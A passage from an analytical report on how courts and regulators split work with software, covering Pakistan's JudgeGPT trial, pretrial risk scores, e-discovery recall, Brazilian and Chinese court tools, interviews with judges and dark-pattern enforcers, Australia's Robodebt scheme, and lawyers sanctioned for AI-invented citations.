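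The researchers also tried to measure the quality of the judgments. Judges submitted roughly 4,000 of their own judgments as part of the course, and a GPT model compared each judge's earlier and later ones for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted training, and in 42% for the control group, although the difference is statistically weak. Two Pakistani lawyers read 90 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, their choices matched the model's 71% of the time and each other's 73% of the time, so the model was about as good a grader as a second lawyer.

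However, the lawyers saw only the judgments, and the model also compared only texts. A judgment that says a tenant admitted owing rent, when she had only repeated her landlord's claim, reads just as well as an accurate one. Another of the paper's measures counts references to statutes and precedents, so an irrelevant precedent scores as much as a decisive one.

To find out whether the interpretations were right, experienced judges would have to read the case files alongside the judgments, without knowing which judges had used JudgeGPT. The reviewers would disagree about some cases, as the human graders of human rights reasoning did, but they would probably agree when a judge had relied on a repealed section or missed an exception. Such a review would be slow and expensive, even for a few hundred files.

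### What the judges asked for

The chat logs show how close JudgeGPT came to interpretation. Mehmood and colleagues used an LLM to classify the judges' prompts by task. Averaged over 805 judges, the most common tasks made up these shares of their conversations:

| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| Open questions about the law | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
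| Finding statutes or cases | 12% |
| Help with deciding a case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |

One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a family suit, which is a question of legal interpretation. Another described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

Compared with the general course, the targeted training led people to use the software less for open legal questions and more for improving and summarising text. The trainers had warned that open questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Answers to open questions also take longer to check. The shift probably reduced the risk of invented law, but the software could still affect interpretation, since summarising and polishing can both change the meaning. Quebec's guidelines advise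 judges against polishing a draft judgment with AI.

A second classification was based on how much the judge had left to the software. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted the text written or edited. In another fifth, the judge left the outcome, the reasoning or the whole opinion to the software, with little guidance beyond the facts. Training seems to have made judges more likely to decide first and then have JudgeGPT write up the decision.

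A fifth is a lot for a tool whose training put responsibility for the decision on the judge. But the logs record only requests, and a judge who asked whether to grant bail may have ignored the answer. Unlike Agudo and colleagues, who used a fictitious system, nobody planted errors to see whether the judges would catch them.

The researchers also estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, assuming that eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it. No court in the trial cut any posts, so the saving is a calculation based on salaries, and it leaves out the labour of building and supporting the system. A court that did cut posts would also have fewer people to check what the software wrote.

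### Risk scores in American courts

Courts have used risk scores for longer than LLMs, and the effects of risk scores are easier to measure because rearrests and missed hearings are recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most of these tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges consult before trial, adds up weighted points for nine factors, including age and criminal history.

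Researchers often test such a tool by measuring how often it gives a higher risk score to a defendant who is later rearrested than to one who isn't. A perfect tool would do this 100% of the time, and random guessing would do it 50% of the time. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found rates of 64% to 73%. The tools predict rearrest better than chance, but a judge who followed them in every case would make many mistakes.

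In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA in real bail hearings, covering 1,891 cases. Judges saw the score and its recommendation in some cases and decided without them in the rest. They chose between releasing the defendant on a signature and requiring a small or a large cash payment. When judges saw the recommendation, they followed it about 70% of the time. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they were too lenient with people who went on to offend or too strict with people who didn't.

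An agreement rate of 70% between judges and software does not necessarily mean that the software has much influence. If a judge would have made the recommended decision in 68 of 100 cases without seeing the recommendation, seeing it may have changed very few decisions. Measuring the influence requires cases decided without the recommendation, which a court does not have if it simply installs the software and counts agreements.

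A later analysis of the trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' unaided decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The PSA made more errors, notably by recommending cash bail for more people who didn't need it. Some of the 30% of departures may therefore have spared defendants an unnecessary payment. A manager who treated every override as misuse of the tool would have pushed the judges towards worse decisions.

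Virginia's experience shows another reason for overrides. The state introduced a risk score at sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges often departed from its recommendations, partly because of offenders' age, and that its influence declined over time. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have traditionally shown young offenders more mercy because they regard them as less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may agree with its prediction but decide that the law treats his youth as a reason for leniency.

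Other departures were harder to defend. Judges were also more lenient than the advice towards some other groups, such as people with jobs, but they gave black offenders longer sentences relative to the advice, which no legitimate aim of sentencing explains. Judges who can override a score may do so out of prejudice as well as mercy, and an override rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Judges may have imprisoned some of them because of something the score didn't record, such as a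 threat made in court, and in that case reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

Another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review examined how well 62 bail judges overrode an algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants when the file showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. The sample is small, but the results suggest that courts would learn more from studying why judges override the algorithm than from trying to reduce the number of overrides.

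Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing and are often overridden. They also cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts had introduced such tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, for example because a court that adopts a risk score may be reforming its bail system in other ways at the same time.

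### Why the laboratory and the courts disagree

These records do not fit well with the laboratory studies in which a wrong rating led people away from a correct judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the field evidence should ease fears of automation bias, but whether it should may depend on why the two kinds of study differ.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Agudo and colleagues knew which ratings were wrong because they had introduced the errors themselves. The Dane County researchers could compare overall error rates, but these could have stayed the same if a judge followed some bad recommendations and benefited from some good ones. A null result overall is therefore compatible with over-reliance in particular cases, although it makes a large one-sided effect unlikely.

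Real cases are also more complicated than laboratory ones, and judges may have aims other than preventing crime, so a score is relevant to only part of their decision. The treatment of young offenders in Virginia fits this explanation well.

Experience may matter too. Virginia's judges had their own ways of sentencing before they had the score, and they gave it less weight over time. This may not reassure a court whose newest judges have never worked without such a tool. Judges may also simply dislike following a points system, in which case the overrides would show that they are independent, but not that their judgement is good.

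For LLMs, the most important explanation is the form of the output. A risk score of five out of six leaves the judge free to decide what follows from it, and she still has to write her own reasons. A drafted judgment has already selected the facts, stated the law and reached a conclusion. Ignoring a score takes no effort, but a judge who rejects a draft may have to write another. She may also find it harder to notice what the draft omits, because it doesn't show what was left out.

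If this is right, the record of risk scores is weak evidence about how judges will treat drafted text. The Pakistani trial is more relevant, and a detection program attributed more of the trained judges' text to AI. But judges can use a draft without relying on it too much, and the trial didn't measure how carefully they checked. A better test would give one group of judges a score and another the same recommendation as several pages of reasons, make some of the recommendations wrong, and measure how often each group followed the wrong ones. Until someone runs such a test, it is plausible but unproven that text constrains judges more than scores do.

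### Document review in litigation

Lawyers have already settled on a division of labour for software that finds relevant documents in lawsuits. In a large American or English case, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Courts have accepted software for this since 2012, when a federal judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The English High Court followed in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in 2016.

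The lawyers first decide what counts as relevant, based on what the parties dispute. They read some documents and label each one relevant or not. The software learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking and correct the software's mistakes, and the software ranks the rest again. When relevant documents become rare, the lawyers stop reading. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, they then read a random sample of the ones they are about to discard. In American federal cases, a lawyer then signs for the search, as she does for a court filing.

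The sample matters because lawyers are poor judges of their own searches. David Blair and M. E. Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, using about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. The lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found only about 20%. The lawyers saw only documents that matched their searches, so they could not see what was missing.

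Suppose a company has 100,000 emails. Its lawyers read the 20,000 that the software ranks highest and confirm that 16,000 are relevant, leaving 80,000 to discard. They read a random sample of 2,000 of those and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. If the same is true of the whole pile, they have missed about 800. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is then:

recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 800) ≈ 95%

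Chance affects the sample, so the true number missed could reasonably be from about 490 to 1,240, which puts recall between about 93% and 97%. A lawyer can put these figures before a judge, and the other side can ask for a larger sample, without either side having to understand how the software's ranking works.

But the figure holds only for the lawyers' definition of relevance. Say the lawsuit is about a misleading countdown clock, and the lawyers labelled emails as relevant if they discussed discounts. The judge later rules that delivery deadlines matter as well, because they bear on what the clock meant. If the discarded pile contains another 4,000 emails about delivery, the lawyers have found only 16,000 of 20,800 relevant documents, and recall is 77%. The software did what it was trained to do, but the lawyers had mischaracterised the dispute. The sample couldn't have revealed their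 mistake because the people reading it used the same definition.

Recall also gives every document equal weight. Most of the 800 missed emails may be copies of harmless newsletters, but one could contain a manager's admission that the clock is a trick.

Even with these limits, document review gives the responsible lawyer a routine estimate of what the software missed, which the judges using JudgeGPT didn't have. The estimate works because two lawyers with the same written definition of relevance will usually agree on whether an email meets it. They would have more trouble sampling a thousand draft judgments for errors of interpretation.

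### Brazil and China

Courts in Brazil and China have built software further into the handling of cases, so it can affect a case before a judge opens the file. Brazil has about eight judges per 100,000 people, several times as many as Pakistan, but around 80 million pending cases. Its Supreme Federal Court began developing a program called Victor with the University of Brasília in 2018. The court normally hears a constitutional appeal only if the question matters beyond the parties. Once it has ruled on such a question, other courts apply the ruling to every case that raises it. Victor reads incoming appeals and suggests which of these established questions each one raises.

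Sorting appeals can come close to legal characterisation. Suppose thousands of pensioners challenge the same deduction from their pensions, and one of them has a contract that promised her an exemption. If the program groups her appeal with the others and nobody notices the contract, her appeal will be decided on the question they raised instead of her own. An official can correct the label, but with so many appeals, officials will probably spend the most time on those the program has trouble classifying, and hers may look easy.

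In December 2024, the same court introduced MARIA, a generative tool that drafts summaries of judges' opinions, reports on the history of a case, and first analyses of some complaints. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted rules in 2025 that require human supervision of such tools and leave judges responsible for their decisions. A judge who starts from MARIA's report can still read the whole file, but the report may determine which parts she opens.

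China's courts use software at even more stages of a case. Many use programs that find similar past decisions. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in certain circumstances, such as when no clear rule governs the dispute. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced an LLM-based system that assists judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment.

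China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that limits AI to an assisting role. Under it, judges make the decisions and are responsible for them, and users may decline the software's help at any time. In practice, that freedom depends on what happens to judges who decline. Some Chinese courts have programs that compare a proposed sentence with those in similar cases and warn the judge if it falls outside the usual range. Some of these courts reportedly send the warning to a senior judge as well.

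A warning of this kind can catch a careless or corrupt sentence, and it serves the consistency that critics of human judging want. But it can also discourage judges from overriding the program. A judge in Dane County could depart from the PSA simply by deciding differently. If a judge knows that an unusual sentence will bring a question from her superior, she may save her departures for the cases she feels most strongly about. Agreement with the program would then be high, and the court might take that as proof that the program is accurate. Each sentence she adjusts to avoid a warning also becomes part of the record that the program uses to check later sentences in similar cases.

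## What judges and regulators say about dividing the work

Court records and chat logs show what judges did with software, but rarely why they kept one task and gave another to the software. Researchers have begun to ask judges about this, and have also asked people who enforce consumer and data protection law, whose work ranges from saving web pages to imposing fines.

Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people in the EU who had experience of detecting deceptive design patterns. The interviews took place between January and April 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Three of the people worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a business, a policy-making body and a campaign group. Deceptive design patterns, or dark patterns, are interfaces that mislead users or push them into choices that benefit the site's owner, such as false low-stock messages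 and cookie banners without a "reject" button.

### Seven phases of enforcement

Rossi and Parkin combined the nine accounts into seven phases:

1. Prevention: the agency publishes guidance, or gives businesses a way to assess their own sites.
2. Sweep: staff or programs visit many websites, sometimes thousands, and save what they find.
3. Screening: the agency decides which sites deserve a closer look. Software can flag sites that exceed a numerical threshold or resemble past cases.
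4. Further information: investigators identify the site's owner, demand company records or inspect the premises without warning.
5. Establishing a violation: someone decides whether the facts breach a particular legal provision.
6. Action: the agency sends a warning or imposes a fine. Small businesses often get a chance to correct the problem first.
7. Checking: the agency returns to see whether the company made the change and kept it.

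Not every organisation carries out every phase. Only a few interviewees mentioned checking, although one warned that a company might restore its old design within a year.

Software was used mainly in the sweep and in screening. Programs visited sites, sometimes behaving like ordinary customers, and saved screenshots with the time of each visit. They also recorded sequences of pages, because a single screenshot can't show whether a timer restarts when it reaches zero. Rossi and Parkin also reviewed detection tools built by academic researchers and found that these usually didn't time-stamp what they collected. An officer could use such a tool to find a suspicious page, but would probably have to capture the page again before relying on it as evidence.

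Some organisations also used software to write the letters in the action phase. People kept the phases that required legal judgement or legal powers, and software helped with the work before and after them.

### Why the tools stop short of a violation

None of the nine thought that a legal process could rely on automated tools alone. Some of the reasons they gave are better grounds than others for leaving the decision to a person.

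Design researchers and lawyers classify websites differently. A researcher's catalogue may list countdown timers as a dark pattern, but consumer law prohibits misleading people, and some timers count down to a real deadline. One consumer protection official told Rossi and Parkin that the mention of a dark pattern "doesn't mean anything to me", because the agency needs a violation of the law. A court can sometimes bring the two classifications closer. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a pre-ticked box doesn't give valid consent. Software can detect pre-ticked boxes, and since that ruling, finding one has come close to finding a violation.

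Most patterns have no such ruling. Case law is especially thin for recent EU statutes such as the Digital Services Act, and a data protection official said the agency wouldn't risk a case without strong evidence. An officer has no more judgments to consult than a program does, so the lack of case law isn't in itself a reason to prefer people. But if the agency wants to be the first to argue that a design is unlawful, someone has to choose that reading of the law and defend it in court.

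Some of the facts an investigator needs don't appear on the website. Checking whether a shop really has "only 2 left", for example, requires its stock records. Some companies also block visits from government internet addresses, and several of the people interviewed expected deception to move onto companies' own servers as scanning improves. These limits are a good reason to give investigators the power to demand records, but they don't show that people judge better than software, since a person looking at the same page couldn't see the shop's stock either.

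The evidence must also withstand a challenge in court. One official wanted a "chain of proof" that a company couldn't break, which requires recording details as small as the browser used to check a site's cookies. Officials worried most about generative AI, because they didn't know whether courts would admit its output, and the rules of evidence differ between EU countries. Better documentation could reduce this problem for data collection, but it would help less with an LLM's explanation of why a page is unlawful, since the explanation may not reflect what determined the answer.

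An agency may also have to justify why it investigated one company and not another. A consumer official warned that agencies might pursue certain practices because "some tools may be easier to build than others". For example, a program that finds missing "reject" buttons is fairly simple to build, so an agency might spend a year on cookie banners and leave more harmful subscription traps unexamined, without anyone having decided that the banners mattered more.

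One consumer official described testing a new LLM-based tool on websites that staff had already examined. The official said it was "quite surprising" that the LLM found more possible dark patterns than the staff had. The staff sometimes disagreed with its assessments, but in many cases it gave them more issues to consider. Another participant reported a tool that wrongly flagged information as missing.

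The official gave no figures, and any tool can find more possible patterns by flagging more pages. Still, an official has no obvious reason to exaggerate what colleagues missed. The account is also a partial exception to Rossi and Parkin's general finding that participants saw AI tools mainly as a way to cover more websites, and less as a way to improve their own skills. Here the software seems to have helped people notice more, while they still decided whether what they noticed mattered.

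### Screening 10,000 shops

A hypothetical example shows why a tool can be valuable for screening but inadequate for establishing a violation. Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 online shops, 5% of which break the law. Its tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the shops that break the law, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it does not flag 90% of the lawful shops.

| | Break the law | Lawful | Total |
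|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags, or 32%, are true violations. The tool wrongly flags a fairly small share of lawful shops, but there are 19 times as many lawful shops as shops in violation.

This helps a great deal with screening. An officer who checked shops at random would find a violation in one out of 20, but among the flagged shops she finds one in about every three. If each check takes an hour, finding 450 violations takes her 1,400 hours instead of about 9,000. However, she misses 50 shops with violations because they weren't flagged.

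If the regulator treated each flag as a finding, it would fine two lawful shops for every guilty one. An officer who reads in the supplier's brochure that the tool is "90% accurate" might easily assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right. Raising the specificity to 99% would reduce the number of lawful shops flagged to 95, and 83% of flags would be true violations. But the regulator would still have to check the flagged shops to find out which 95 were innocent.

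The regulator may not want all 450 cases. One consumer official told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". If this one can pursue 40 cases a year, it might prefer a stricter setting that flags only 40% of guilty shops and 1% of lawful ones. That would produce 295 flags, about two-thirds of them correct, and waste less of its officers' time. Missing 300 guilty shops would matter little this year, because the regulator couldn't have pursued them anyway. But if the strict setting catches only blatant violations, companies that mislead people more subtly may go unexamined every year.

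The calculation also assumes that someone already knows which shops break the law. Researchers often test detection tools against screenshots that people have labelled as containing a dark pattern, so a sensitivity of 90% may mean only that the tool finds 90% of the timers. If most of those timers are genuine, far fewer than 32% of its flags will be violations. To measure how well the tool detects violations, the regulator would have to investigate a sample of shops and reach a legal conclusion about each.

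### What American judges report

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a short survey to 502 randomly selected US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools built for lawyers to general chatbots. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks:

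| Task | Share of judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges, and the survey doesn't show what kind of decisions they meant.

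In their comments, many judges separated research from reasoning and writing. One who lets clerks research with AI wrote, "We make the decision. We write the opinions." Several described AI as a starting point for unfamiliar areas of law. They apparently considered this safe because somebody verifies the results afterwards. But Agudo and colleagues' experiments suggest that seeing the software's answer first is also risky. One judge who was very concerned about AI suggested asking it for alternative conclusions after chambers had reached an answer, an order that fits those results better.

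Judges also disagree about whether their staff may use AI. A third permit it in their chambers, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it and 24% have no official policy. One judge let clerks try a commercial research tool, then banned AI for case research after the team decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. Another had no official policy and told staff that they could consult AI, a search engine or their cousin, as long as the result was correct. Where there is no binding federal rule, a clerk's use of AI may depend mainly on her judge.

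The survey's random sample is an advantage over studies of volunteers, but the judges still chose whether to reply. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the whole group. That margin accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for the possibility that the 390 who didn't reply use AI more or less than those who did. The true share of users would be about 45% instead of 62% if users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, and about 76% if non-users were twice as likely to reply. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts that do most to settle what federal law means.

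The judges' answers were also inconsistent. Asked about tools, 38% said they had never used any of those listed, but asked about tasks, 51% said they didn't use AI in their work. Fifteen of the judges who said they didn't use AI had just reported using at least one of the tools, three of them weekly. Perhaps they thought their use was too trivial to count, or didn't think of a feature in their usual legal database as AI. The judges also had to answer for their clerks, and some admitted they didn't know what their clerks did.

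People answering a survey may also leave out uses they aren't proud of. The logs of Pakistan's JudgeGPT include requests for whole opinions, a use that a judge might not mention to a researcher. These logs come from a different country and a different tool, so they don't contradict the American survey.

A smaller American project shows how much the choice of participants matters. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reports on 13 one-hour interviews with state and federal judges in ten states. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes the judges as early adopters, all of whom used generative AI. They found it most useful for administrative work such as planning courses and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Even these early adopters insisted that AI should only be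 used to speed up certain tasks.

### Where British judges draw the line

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three hour-long focus groups in 2025 for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, asking 12 serving British judges about the reasons for such limits. Five sat on the UK Supreme Court, five on the High Court and one on the Court of Appeal. Only one, a circuit judge, sat in the county court, where most people with a civil dispute would meet a judge.

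Whether judges would let software handle the facts of a case depended on their court. Appeal judges were happy to let software set out the facts, because a lower court has already found them and restating them is "extremely tedious". For trial judges, finding the facts is a large part of the job and may depend on who is telling the truth. One trial judge placed this task "very much on the human side of the boundary".

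The judges also disagreed about how much of a judgment is routine. One wanted software to write up the facts, the statute, the earlier cases and the arguments, which make up about three-quarters of many English judgments, and leave the judge to add the decision. Others regarded writing as part of deciding. One said that a critical part of writing the difficult section is "to think through the result in a human way". *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that the advisory committee for New York's courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Such a rule is hard to apply if writing is part of deciding. A judge who discovers while writing that her argument doesn't work may change her mind, but she may never discover this if she asks AI for a draft that supports the result she already favours.

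Judges' views also depended on what was at stake. One could imagine a "cheap and cheerful AI tool" resolving a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to imprison someone or take away their children. Another thought society might insist on a human decision about children as a matter of principle, even if AI would do it better. The same discussion included the caveat that attitudes might change after 15 years of machines deciding everything else.

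The judges disagreed less predictably about sentencing. One thought that for most minor offences, having a human involved "is negative", because each judge's preferences affect the result. This view contradicts the common assumption that criminal cases should be left entirely to humans.

Several arguments concerned what courts would lose by relying on AI. A losing party may accept a result more easily after a human judge has listened, which one judge described as the "catharsis" of a trial. Someone who reads the original papers may notice a document that doesn't fit and that a summary would have left out. The Supreme Court's judges discuss each case together and sometimes divide three to two, but one of them presumed that AI would offer a single line of reasoning. That presumption is doubtful, because different models do give conflicting answers to legal questions, but it's less clear that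 those conflicts would help anyone the way an argument between colleagues does.

Poor reliability was the most immediate obstacle. Several judges had tested chatbots on cases they knew well and received plausible but wrong answers, in one instance the opposite of what the court had decided. This obstacle is the most likely to weaken as models improve. The discussions took place in 2025, so some judges may already have changed their minds.

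Solovey and colleagues report that the judges also wanted evidence. One proposed giving AI to a randomly chosen half of judges and comparing how often each group's decisions were appealed, although another participant thought this might take "500 years" to produce enough data. The Pakistani trial measured something similar in much less time, but its result for appeals was uncertain.

### The interest in being irreplaceable

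The people in these studies were mostly discussing their own jobs. Judges and regulators who call their central work impossible to automate may be right, but they also have status, salaries and budgets to protect. One British judge acknowledged part of this, saying that High Court judges usually take a large pay cut when they leave private practice and that if the work stops being enjoyable, "people will not follow that".

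The judges' division of the work matches their tastes fairly closely. They offered to hand over extensions of time, proofreading and the recital of facts, which they found boring, and kept deliberation, legal puzzles and the writing of difficult judgments, which many of them enjoyed. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the division is right. This doesn't make their reasons bad, since a task may be enjoyable because it requires judgement.

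Other legal professions divide their work in similar ways. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports interviews with 17 US public defence professionals, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They saw most potential for AI in reviewing large volumes of digital evidence, and least in courtroom representation and defence strategy. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), many legal experts wouldn't delegate final legal writing even to a system that drafted well, although a few wouldn't rule out any task as long as a person supervised it. These interviews can't show whether the same kinds of judgement are hard to automate in every profession, or whether every profession tends to regard its most prestigious work as the part that software can't do.

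Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. The official who admitted that an LLM found patterns their staff had missed gained nothing by doing so, and neither did the judge who thought human involvement made minor sentencing worse. Rossi and Parkin's criticism of academic detection tools is also more credible because Rossi helped develop one of the tools they reviewed.

The reasons also differ in how easily someone else can check them. Anyone can confirm a regulator's statement that a website doesn't reveal the shop's stock. A judge's claim that losing parties take comfort from a human face is harder to check because it is about other people's feelings, and none of these studies asked any losing parties.

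## Failures and who answered for them

The judges and regulators in those interviews mostly described work that had gone as planned. Public inquiries and court rulings examine failures, and they often establish who should have noticed the problem and what happened to the people who missed it. The largest of these failures did not involve AI.

### How Robodebt produced debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare overpayments. It looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official overview of the later inquiry. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the department with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, it spread the annual figure evenly over the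 year and calculated a debt from that.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose Mia earns 2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other 13. She reports her earnings correctly. Averaging her total of 26,000 over the year assigns her 1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. Mia was entitled to the full 600 in each fortnight without work. With an income of 1,000 she would have been entitled to only 150, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of 450 on 13 occasions, and she gets a bill for 5,850 even though she owes nothing.

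The calculation works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income changes. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

The missing legal judgement was whether the legislation allowed the department to treat an average as proof of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. Because the question was about finding facts, it may have looked like one for the people who matched the data, but the answer depended on the statute.

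### How officials avoided the legal question

LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, traces the proposal to a DHS minute of June 2014, which didn't identify the legislation as an obstacle. In October, DHS described the idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS asked for legal advice and was told in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time.

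So someone had asked the right question and received the right answer within six months, but the scheme went ahead anyway. A cabinet committee considered the proposal in 2015. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the submission.

Several other people could have stopped it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual appeals. But each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep averaging for everyone else. Citron had warned that individual hearings are a poor way to fix a systemic fault.

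The Commonwealth Ombudsman also opened an investigation in 2017, and the NACC found that an official intentionally misled those investigators too. The Royal Commission nevertheless severely criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). In 2018 the head of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but the scheme ran for at least ten more months. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that one woman's debt, calculated by averaging, was invalid, and the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

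### Who answered for Robodebt

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to return the money, drop the remaining demands and pay A$112 million in compensation (TRT World, *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*), an average of A$280 each for 400,000 people.

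The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme, originally meant to recover A$1.7 billion, had been "neither fair nor legal". The claimants returned to court with evidence the inquiry had uncovered, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Roughly A$1.76 billion of that is refunds and cancelled debts, money the government never had a right to.

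Holding the institution responsible was therefore expensive, although taxpayers bore the cost. Individual responsibility took longer to establish. The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC, including Scott Morrison, a former minister who later became prime minister. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered that decision, and an investigation began in April 2025.

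In its report, published on 11 March, the NACC (2026) found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, the official who misled the Ombudsman, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four had not. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions they made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was too weak.

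Morrison was among the four. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. He welcomed this and said that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them. Ministers do have to rely on their departments, but they can also ask whether anyone has obtained legal advice, and in this case someone had.

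The Public Service Commission dealt with conduct that fell short of corruption. It concluded in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of DHS, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Agencies could reprimand, fine or demote those who still worked for them.

Both corruption findings in the NACC's report are about misleading other people. The report made no finding against anyone for the original mistake, because misreading the statute, or failing to ask what it meant, was not corrupt. In Elish's moral crumple zones, an operator close to the machine absorbs the blame. Here no officer had to sign each debt, so there was no such operator to blame, but there was also nobody whose job was to notice that Mia had been out of work.

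### Cases that nobody could find

Fabricated citations are much smaller failures, and courts have been quicker to identify a responsible person. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. One of the passenger's New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several judgments. A colleague signed the brief without reading the judgments. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and the judge asked for copies, the two lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had produced.

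The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding that they acted in bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". Either lawyer could have discovered the problem by trying to read the sources he cited.

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together in *Ayinde*. In the first, a homeless man's claim against a London council, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research.

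The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about how others had trained and supervised her. It referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not worked.

In November 2026 two senior judges described a prosecutor's explanation for citing a nonexistent precedent as "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. The Crown Prosecution Service had already apologised to the High Court that summer for two invented cases in extradition appeals, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими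 ШІ законами та показаннями свідків*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

### A wider range of penalties

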